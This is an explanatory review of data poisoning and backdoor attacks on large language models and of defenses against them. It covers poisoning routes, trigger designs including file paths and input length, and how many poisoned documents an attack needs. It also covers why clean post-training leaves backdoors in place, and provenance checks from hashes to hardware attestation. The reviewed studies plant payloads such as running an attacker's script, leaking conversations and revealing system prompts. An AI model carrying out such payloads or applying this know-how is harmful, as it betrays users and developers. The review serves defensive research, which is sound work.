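# Defenses shared between data poisoning and backdoor attacks on large language models

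## What poisoning and backdoors are

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The two overlap because poisoned data is one common way to plant a backdoor, and developers of large language models use many of the same defenses against both. These defenses vary in effectiveness, for reasons that depend on how developers train a model and what makes a planted behaviour appear.

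### How training works and where outsiders get in

To collect training text, a crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads web pages in bulk. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Curation software then extracts the readable text from each page, drops unwanted languages, applies rules of thumb about length and repetition, removes duplicates and often scores the rest for quality. In pretraining, the model learns from the remaining text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

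Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other AI systems then compare answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, describes two ways to use these comparisons. Developers can train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Or they can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. For agents, which run commands and use other software, developers may add reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can check. Once the model is in use, many products also retrieve documents from a database or the web and give them to the model along with the user's question.

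The crawl is the widest opening for outsiders. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on somebody else's web page ends up in a pretraining set. They multiplied three shares:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of roughly 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers swapped their own text into saved copies of these pages, 71.9% of it survived text extraction, and 5.5% of what remained passed curation. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters they used. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate does not account for protections against automated posting. Another developer's filters would give a different figure.

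Some material of this kind has already reached training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three tools that website owners run against AI crawlers. Two of them trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third serves plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three addresses running such tools, and one page had reached FineWeb, a released pretraining set. They also ran the faulty code through a public curation pipeline. It passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, although two thirds of the samples contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic. This kind of curation checks a document's form but not its correctness. These findings do not establish whether a few hundred stray pages affect any model.

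Post-training data is harder for attackers to reach. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that attack research assumes access too readily, because developers supervise the production of this data, clean it before use and seldom publish it. But in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could be among them, though they concede that few people have studied how feasible this is. Outsiders can also influence preference data when it comes from votes on Reddit comments. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines another route, which applies to agents. Developers record an agent's actions in an environment and train on the recordings, so whoever controls the environment can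 poison the recordings without touching the dataset itself.

Developers also download other people's checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and train them further. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks in which the backdoor is already in the weights before the user starts fine-tuning. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that SafeTensors, a safer file format, guards against malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, but not against malicious behaviour in the model.

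Finally, attackers can tamper with the documents a model retrieves. Unlike the earlier attacks, this doesn't change the model's weights. A tampered document can mislead the model when it is retrieved, but deleting the document removes the cause.

### Route and behaviour

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for these attacks, defines poisoning as interference with a model during its training. It distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training process or the model's parameters. Research papers use the term less consistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use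 "poisoning" only for tampered data, while others apply it to any tampered training, including cases where the victim simply receives a bad model.

"Poisoning" refers to how a fault got into the model, while "backdoor" refers to a fault that shows only under certain conditions. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". In a backdoor, a trigger switches on a behaviour called the payload, and the model behaves normally on other inputs. The trigger may be a string, a topic, a file path, a date or even the length of the input. A fault may or may not come from poisoning and, independently, may or may not be a backdoor, which gives four combinations.

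Always-on poisoning needs no trigger, and its effect shows on ordinary inputs. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) gave an early demonstration, biasing models toward one side of a comparison for any user who asked about it. Graf and colleagues repeated the idea with pairs such as Citroen and Renault, adding short question-and-answer texts that favoured one name. When these texts made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured name in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the difference, leaving 54.0% against 51.3%.

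Poisoned data with a trigger produces a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path. On a standard set of ordinary shell tasks, the poisoned models produced it in 0.0% of samples. Vassilev and colleagues say in their glossary that a trigger must be rare in normal use, so that nobody notices it. Hu and colleagues' trigger is rare for most users, but it would appear very often on Anthropic's machines.

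A backdoor can also exist without poisoned data. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) assumes an attacker who can edit a model's weights before deployment and adds a calculated change to them. The altered model is meant to keep refusing harmful requests unless the trigger accompanies them. The attacker needs a few public examples to calibrate the change, but the developer doesn't train on poisoned data.

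A model can also have a fault that is neither poisoning nor a backdoor. Suppose a popular recipe site misprints a safe cooking temperature, other sites copy the figure, and a model repeats it to users. Nobody planted the error, so it is not poisoning, and it is not a backdoor even if it appears only for certain wordings of the question. Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy for this reason. Developers still have to consider them, because the cause of a bad answer is usually unknown when the answer first appears.

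### The error rates

Experiments on attacks and defenses report a small set of rates. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears; for a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average,

ASR = (1/n) Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ)),

where M(xᵢ) is the model's output on the i-th of n test inputs, yᵢ is the reference answer, and F is 1 if the attack succeeded on that input and 0 if it failed. Some researchers let F take values in between, for instance to grade how insulting a reply is. A defensive test has two rates of its own. Its detection rate is the share of bad items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags wrongly.

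The numbers in this table are invented. A developer screens 10,000 documents, 100 of which are poisoned. In a separate trial, a tester runs a backdoored model on 400 prompts.

| Items | Total | Flagged, or showing the payload | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 100 | 80 | detection rate 80% |
| Clean documents | 9,900 | 198 | false positive rate 2% |
| Prompts with the trigger | 200 | 150 | attack success rate 75% |
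| Prompts without the trigger | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

Even with a false positive rate of only 2%, 198 of the 278 flagged documents are clean. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the share of flagged documents that are clean grows with the size of the collection. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a collection of a billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, the same screen would catch 200 of them and wrongly flag about 20 million clean documents.

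Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the experimenter allows. A payload that appears in 2% of single attempts will appear at least once in 32 independent attempts about 48% of the time (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is a 32-attempt figure, while their 0.0% on ordinary tasks is a rate per sample, so the two aren't directly comparable. There is still a real gap between them, because a per-sample rate of 0.0% stays near zero over 32 attempts.

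Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model does not produce the payload when given a string that resembles the trigger but differs from it. A high value means the backdoor is precise, so a tester is unlikely to set it off by guessing something close to the trigger.

### Testing through replies and testing through weights

A customer who uses a model over the internet can send inputs and read replies, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to each token. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access. It is enough to find always-on poisoning if the tester asks about the right subject. To find a backdoor, the tester also has to hit on the trigger, and ordinary tests do not help much. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean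 model.

Someone who holds the weights can also record the model's internal activity on a given input, calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, or compare the weights with an earlier copy. Many defenses depend on this access. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts poisoning defenses by stage. In its account, defenses used before training examine the data, while those used during or after training rely on access to the model's internals, and those used after training also need a small set of clean data.

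Access to the weights is not enough, however, to determine whether a model has a backdoor. Nobody can read a behaviour directly from billions of numbers, so a test has to look for some expected sign of a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. A company that downloads a checkpoint also often lacks the training data, and only the original developer is likely to have both the data and the weights.

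### Why the defenses overlap

Poisoning and backdoors can share defenses for two reasons. Both are often introduced through training data, so checking the data's source or contents can stop either one, even if the defender doesn't know which the attacker intended. Both also usually change the model, so a tester can look for signs of an attack by prompting the model or examining its internals. A defense fails when the condition it relies on doesn't hold. For example, screening training data can't detect a backdoor written directly into the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that meets neither condition. The attacker alters only the chat template, the part of a downloaded model file that arranges the conversation before the model processes it, and leaves the training data and weights unchanged. Comparing the file with the original provider's version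 would still reveal the change.

The defenses below are in roughly the order a developer would use them. Data provenance is a record, begun at collection, of where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed. Data governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that determine which data and models may enter training. Cross-source verification means accepting a claim, record or output only when independent sources or models agree on it. Data screening removes data that looks harmful or abnormal before training starts. Once there is a model to test, diagnostic prompts are inputs chosen to reveal a hidden fault, and trigger search is an attempt to recover an unknown trigger, usually from the model's weights or internal activity. If a fault is found, training data attribution estimates which training examples caused it.

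## When the planted behaviour appears

Developers can use many of the same defenses against always-on poisoning and backdoors, but a given defense rarely works equally well on both. This is mainly because testers encounter the two kinds of fault at very different rates.

### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. If x is the input, y a possible output and T the trigger, then

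p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T,

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

A backdoored model's outputs normally follow a baseline distribution. When the trigger is present, they follow a target distribution, which is the behaviour the attacker wants. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned. Because both are probability distributions, a trigger can make the payload likely without making it certain.

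Always-on poisoning changes the model's default behaviour rather than adding a separate behaviour that a trigger activates. The change applies to every input but makes almost no difference on most of them. For example, a model biased toward Citroen still explains the tides as before. The change shows whenever a question bears on what the attacker planted.

Real models follow the conditional policy only roughly. On shell tasks with a harmless identifier in place of the trigger, Hu and colleagues' backdoored models produced the payload in up to 0.06% of samples, while clean models never did. Near-miss versions of a trigger also work on some models, which helps with trigger search. The condition "x contains T" covers only triggers that are strings. A more general version allows any condition on the input, such as its topic or length.

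### What ordinary testing can find

Suppose a fault shows on a share q of the prompts a tester might use. One randomly chosen prompt misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one prompt reveals the fault is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Share of prompts that show the fault (q) | Chance of seeing it in 100 prompts | Chance in 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
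|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | about 3 million |

When q is small, a tester needs about 3/q prompts for a 95% chance.

For a backdoor, q is roughly the share of test prompts that contain the trigger multiplied by the attack success rate per attempt. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in 50.9% of single samples when a request included a path containing "anthropic". If one test prompt in 10,000 had such a path, q would be about 0.00005, and 10,000 prompts would have about a 40% chance of revealing the backdoor. If the tester put such paths into 20 different requests, the backdoor would almost certainly show. So q depends on the test prompts as much as on the model, and it is zero or close to zero for a test set that never contains the trigger, however large the set is.

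*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a backdoor that fires on obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 texts with no prompt to see whether any came near the trigger. Only one did, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the backdoor because its tone was not obsessive.

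The formula also holds only if the tester recognises the fault on sight. A command that downloads and runs a stranger's script is easy to recognise, but to detect a preference for Citroen the tester has to compare rates, because a clean model also prefers Citroen about half the time. With 100 comparisons, chance typically moves each rate by about five points, so the 19-point gap that Graf and colleagues found would stand out, provided the tester knows roughly what a clean model would do. Detecting a gap of two or three points would take thousands of comparisons, even though ordinary prompts are enough to elicit always-on poisoning.

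### Strings and meanings as triggers

Many experiments use a rare string as the trigger. Souly and colleagues used a made-up tag in one set of experiments and three Latin-sounding words in another. A rare string almost never occurs by chance, so random testing is very unlikely to find it. But the attacker has to get the string into the input, by typing it or by leaving it on a page the model will read.

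If the trigger is an ordinary string, the attacker doesn't have to supply it, because the victim does. Hu and colleagues compared rare and ordinary triggers in models of the Qwen3 design, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. The rare trigger was a run of ten unusual punctuation marks, and the ordinary one was the path containing "anthropic". The table gives attack success after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

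| Model size | Ordinary string, single sample | Ordinary string, at least one of 32 | Rare string, single sample | Rare string, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues justify the 32-sample measure by noting that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-sample figures better indicate what happens on one request.

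The two columns for each trigger also show that successes cluster on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per sample, at least one of 32 samples would succeed about 44% of the time, not 10.5%. Differences between the three training runs explain only a small part of this gap. Evidently, some prompts produce the payload repeatedly and most never do, so a tester with a fixed budget should try many different prompts rather than sample the same one many times.

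The trigger may not be the only cause of the gap between the two kinds of string. The ordinary-string test consisted of setup requests, where a command that fetches a script is fairly natural. For the rare-string test, Hu and colleagues deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The ordinary trigger did generalise well to new paths. After fine-tuning, the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts with paths that were not in the poison and 92.2% of prompts with paths that were in it.

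A trigger can also be a meaning, a style or a circumstance. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with triggers such as a city named in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a block of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. Some of these would be much easier for a tester to find than others. Translating a test set into a few dozen languages would probably expose a language trigger. The address block covers 65,536 of about 4.3 billion addresses, so a random address would fall inside it about once in 65,536 draws, and a tester would first have to think of varying the address. Souly and colleagues also list triggers that earlier researchers built from sentence structure, punctuation and mentions of events after the model's deployment. Testers cannot sample real texts about such events before the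 model is released.

Attackers can also combine conditions. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks in which several triggers must all be present. If two triggers each occur independently in one prompt in a thousand, both occur in one in a million. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a version in which the pieces of the trigger are spread over a whole conversation, so single-question tests would miss it.

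### Input length as a trigger

In all of these cases the trigger is something in the text or its meaning. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the length of the input. Because a language model processes tokens in parallel, it needs separate information about their positions to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The model can infer the input's length from this information, so it can learn to use length as a trigger.

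If L(x) is the number of tokens in the input, the backdoor can activate above a threshold (L(x) ≥ τ), within a band (τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂) or at an exact length (L(x) = τ). In the basic experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to sort news articles by topic. The poisoned examples were articles whose length met the condition, labelled with the attacker's topic. The attack success rate was above 96% for every model and every kind of condition, compared with a baseline of about 25%, which is how often a clean model gives the attacker's topic. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91.4%.

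The researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. The model gave the target topic 24.2% of the time, and adding the same amount to every position did not change this. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignores had no effect. The backdoor therefore responds to the distances between the tokens that the model attends to, not to the raw size of the input.

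The switch is gradual because position is a smooth signal. In another experiment, the payload was to reveal the system prompt, with a threshold of 64 tokens. The model did this for 15% of inputs at 60 tokens and 100% at 67.

A length trigger can also activate without an attacker. Wen and colleagues simulated ordinary conversations with a model whose payload was a tool call that emails the conversation to an outsider. The model leaked the conversation in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% above 700.

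Three existing defenses did poorly against the attack because its trigger is the length of the input. ONION deletes words that look out of place, but the inputs contained none. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 90.5% only because the deletions shortened the inputs from 100 to about 90 tokens. BAIT, which searches for suspicious target outputs, flagged nothing. STRIP mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It gave almost no signal on inputs of 25 to 34 tokens and a strong one on inputs of 65 to 70, because the added text pushed the longer inputs past the length threshold.

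A length trigger is not especially hard to find. Wen and colleagues recommend asking similar questions at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes. In the formula, q for a threshold trigger is near zero in a test set of short prompts and near one in a set of long ones. An exact-length trigger is harder to find because a tester would have to come close to the right number of tokens.

### Borderline cases

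A bias that appears only on one topic is the hardest case to classify. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* classifies its planted beliefs, such as a preference for HP printers over Epson ones, as an attack without a trigger, even though the bias appears only in specific comparisons. *Lethe* classifies attacks that respond to meaning or topic as backdoors but calls them "triggerless", so the two works use similar terms for different things.

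A workable way to tell whether a topic is a trigger is to ask whether the behaviour could have appeared without it. A preference between printers can only show when somebody asks about printers, so the topic is part of the payload and the fault is always-on poisoning with a narrow subject. If a question about printers made the model write insecure code, the topic would be a trigger, because insecure code could have appeared on any programming request. A tester checking for bias between printer brands knows to ask about printers, but one checking for insecure code has no reason to mention them.

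However, some faults without a trigger are harder to find than some backdoors. A poisoned model might insert a security flaw into one in every thousand programs it writes, regardless of the request. A test of 100 programming requests would then reveal the flaw only about 10% of the time. By contrast, a backdoor that activates once a conversation exceeds 700 tokens would behave much like always-on poisoning for someone who holds long conversations.

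*You Are the Trigger* also cites a case that the conditional policy does not cover, in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model. No input to the original model sets off the behaviour, so prompting that model would not reveal it. The tester would have to fine-tune a copy and test that.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* showed in 2024 that poison added only during pretraining could survive post-training. The researchers trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data containing 0.1% poison, then put them through clean fine-tuning and preference training. A backdoor that produced gibberish and one that repeated the user's prompt both survived, as did the planted beliefs. A backdoor for obeying harmful requests did not measurably survive. The gibberish backdoor still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens. Because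 every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiments could not separate the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues separated the two. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of clean text. They ran each setting three times, which made 72 models. The payload was again gibberish. They measured it by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

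A hundred poisoned documents were not enough at any model size. With 250, the attack succeeded at every size, and the rise in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

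The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example alters the model, moved the required number between 20 and 90.

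Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes the gibberish payload as low-stakes and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that 250 documents are not enough for a harder payload. Their single runs with 250 documents had 0.0% success after post-training at all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 1.4% on the rare string, counting a success if any of 32 samples succeeded. The 92.7% result used about half a million documents.

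Documents are also a poor unit for comparing the two experiments. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200 tokens, judging from the shares they report, so 250 contained only about 50,000. The experiments also used different payloads, and Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training, while the 250-document result comes from models that had only been pretrained, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the harder payload. Hu and colleagues' smaller runs also don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for the harder payload. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. These results come from single runs and are too irregular to support a rule.

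Which quantity matters may depend on whether the clean data contradicts the poison. Clean text that never contains the trigger doesn't show the model how to respond to it, so adding more dilutes the poison without contradicting it. That would make the number of poisoned documents decisive, as Souly and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues tested the opposite case by adding correctly labelled examples that met the length condition. With 100 of these, attack success fell to 78.1% for an exact length and 86.7% for a band, but only to 94.9% for a threshold.

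For always-on poisoning, much of the clean data on the same subject contradicts the poison, so the poisoned share of the training data probably matters more. The share can also matter for other attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, which the section on screening covers. When an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, a developer can't rely on a larger dataset for protection. A filter that removes 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

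### Why clean post-training can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. A backdoored model already answers examples without the trigger much as a clean model would, so training on them does not directly correct the payload. But training on ordinary examples can directly correct a planted bias. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, less than 15% of the preference shift remained after clean fine-tuning.

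Hu and colleagues' results show that post-training can make a backdoor more effective. At 4 billion parameters, success with the ordinary string averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, then stayed about level through preference training and reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which it would act as an agent, and that clean fine-tuning taught it this format, which allowed the planted behaviour to appear. A developer who tested only the base model would have underestimated how often the backdoor would work after fine-tuning.

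The form of the poison also made a large difference. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, and others stated the association as if it were a fact about a computer system. After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models reached 3.2% with the demonstrations and 92.7% with the statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response but don't correct a false belief that the model can draw on in new settings. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not test it directly.

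Clean training weakens some backdoors because the weights that carry the planted behaviour also serve other purposes and change during training. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their prompt-revealing model on an unrelated task, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model did as well on the new task as one without a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining eroded the German-switching backdoor only slowly. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, enough harmless examples brought the success rate close to zero.

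Training aimed at the payload works faster, even when the trigger is unknown. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and the same approach almost eliminated it in a smaller open model. The developer must know or guess the payload to choose such examples. Safety training already targets compliance with harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor for obeying them did not survive in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. The trigger still often made those models produce incoherent text, so a low attack success rate after training doesn't prove that the model has returned to its clean behaviour.

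Backdoors may also be harder to remove from larger models. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Souly and colleagues, deliberately trained backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Hu and colleagues' success rates also rise with model size, though only up to 4 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training removes backdoors more effectively. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against it. It worked without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested.

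## Proving where training data came from

Removing a backdoor after training is unreliable, so developers have good reason to keep poisoned data out of the training set. One way is to check the data's provenance, the record of its origin and handling.

Such a record can support a claim of integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the document since a certain point, and a claim of authenticity, meaning that the document comes from the source it names. Neither claim implies that the document is harmless. A contractor could write 250 poisoned examples, sign them and deliver them intact, and the record would still be correct.

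### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties that make hashes useful for security: it is very hard to find two files with the same hash, and very hard to construct a file that matches a given hash. A developer who saves h = H(x) when collecting document x can later compute H(x′) for a copy x′. If H(x′) differs from h, the copy has changed.

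A hash alone does not show who made the record, and an attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures address this. The publisher signs the file's digest with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains the usual security standard, which is that even someone who has seen many signed messages can't feasibly forge a signature on a new one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but that could be someone who stole the key.

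### A Merkle tree of eight records

With a single hash of a whole dataset, an auditor would need the entire dataset to check one record. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For eight records r₁ to r₈, with ‖ meaning "joined to", the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single records | h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂), and so on to h₈ |
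| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆, h₇₈ |
| Fours | h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈) |
| Root | R = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈) |

Altering r₃ changes h₃, which changes h₃₄, then h₁₂₃₄ and finally R. The other 11 hashes stay the same, but anyone who saved the original root can tell that the dataset has changed.

Now suppose an auditor has only the root and wants to know whether r₃ belongs to the dataset. The publisher sends r₃ and three sibling hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor then computes

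h₃ = H(r₃),

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄),

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄),

R = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈).

If the result matches the published root, r₃ was in the dataset when the publisher computed that root. Doubling the dataset adds one sibling hash to the proof, so a proof for a billion records needs 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte with SHA-256.

A dishonest publisher could still sign two different roots and show them to different customers, or quietly replace an old root with a new one. An append-only log makes this easier to catch. It is a shared list that people can add to, but nobody can change or remove entries without detection. The log is often a Merkle tree that adds each new entry at the right-hand end, so anyone who kept an earlier root of the log can check that the earlier entries are still there. The log shows that someone made a statement by a certain time, but not that the statement is true.

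### When data changes between collection and training

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed what can go wrong without such records. They studied ten image datasets, most of which paired images with captions. The publishers released lists of web addresses instead of the images for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, and each user downloaded the images later.

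This arrangement is weak because the content at an address can change after the publisher indexes it. Domain names also expire, and a new owner can then serve anything from the old address. The researchers estimated that control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, would have cost $60. To test whether such a small share could matter, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

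Datasets built from periodic snapshots have a different weakness. Wikipedia's moderators usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records, without editing anything, that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

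A dataset's publisher can protect users from attackers who later change its content by releasing a SHA-256 hash of each item. The user's download tool then discards anything that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the publisher's original copy was clean, but it also discards harmless changes, such as a resized image. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded 62% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

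Carlini and colleagues suggest protecting snapshots by making their timing unpredictable or delaying their release. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and moderators took 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, the edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90). Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. With a delay of one day, moderators would reverse 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% with a delay of five minutes. Both methods make snapshots slower to produce, work less well for articles that few people watch, and don't help if an edit looks fine to a human reviewer.

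The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download tool that accounted for about 75% of the requests they observed. Publishing hashes is not enough, because two older face datasets already had them and most download scripts ignored them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, including one made for the Falcon language models, had no hashes. The researchers also told Wikipedia about the snapshot problem, but they don't report any change to how it makes snapshots.

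Language model developers who start from Common Crawl download stored copies of pages, so a page that changes after the crawl does not affect them. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, there is no trusted earlier version of the web to compare the crawl with. Hashes can protect the archive from later tampering, but not from poison that was already on a page when the crawler visited.

Processing is also a problem, because text that a developer has extracted from a page and filtered no longer matches the page's original hash. Balan and colleagues say that current pipelines cannot fully verify this stage. To keep the processed text linked to the original page, the developer has to record the input, program and output of every step.

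### Recording the training run

Even a verified dataset proves little about a model unless the developer can show that the training run used it. Hardware attestation is one way to show this. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the result. For a training step, the signed statement can include hashes of the data, the code and settings, the starting weights and the resulting weights. Anyone who trusts the hardware then has evidence that this code turned these inputs into this model.

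*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built on such statements. Each statement contains the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to the processing of its data. The statements go into an append-only log. In preliminary tests on fine-tuning two small models, including the early language model BERT, the system lengthened training by less than 8%.

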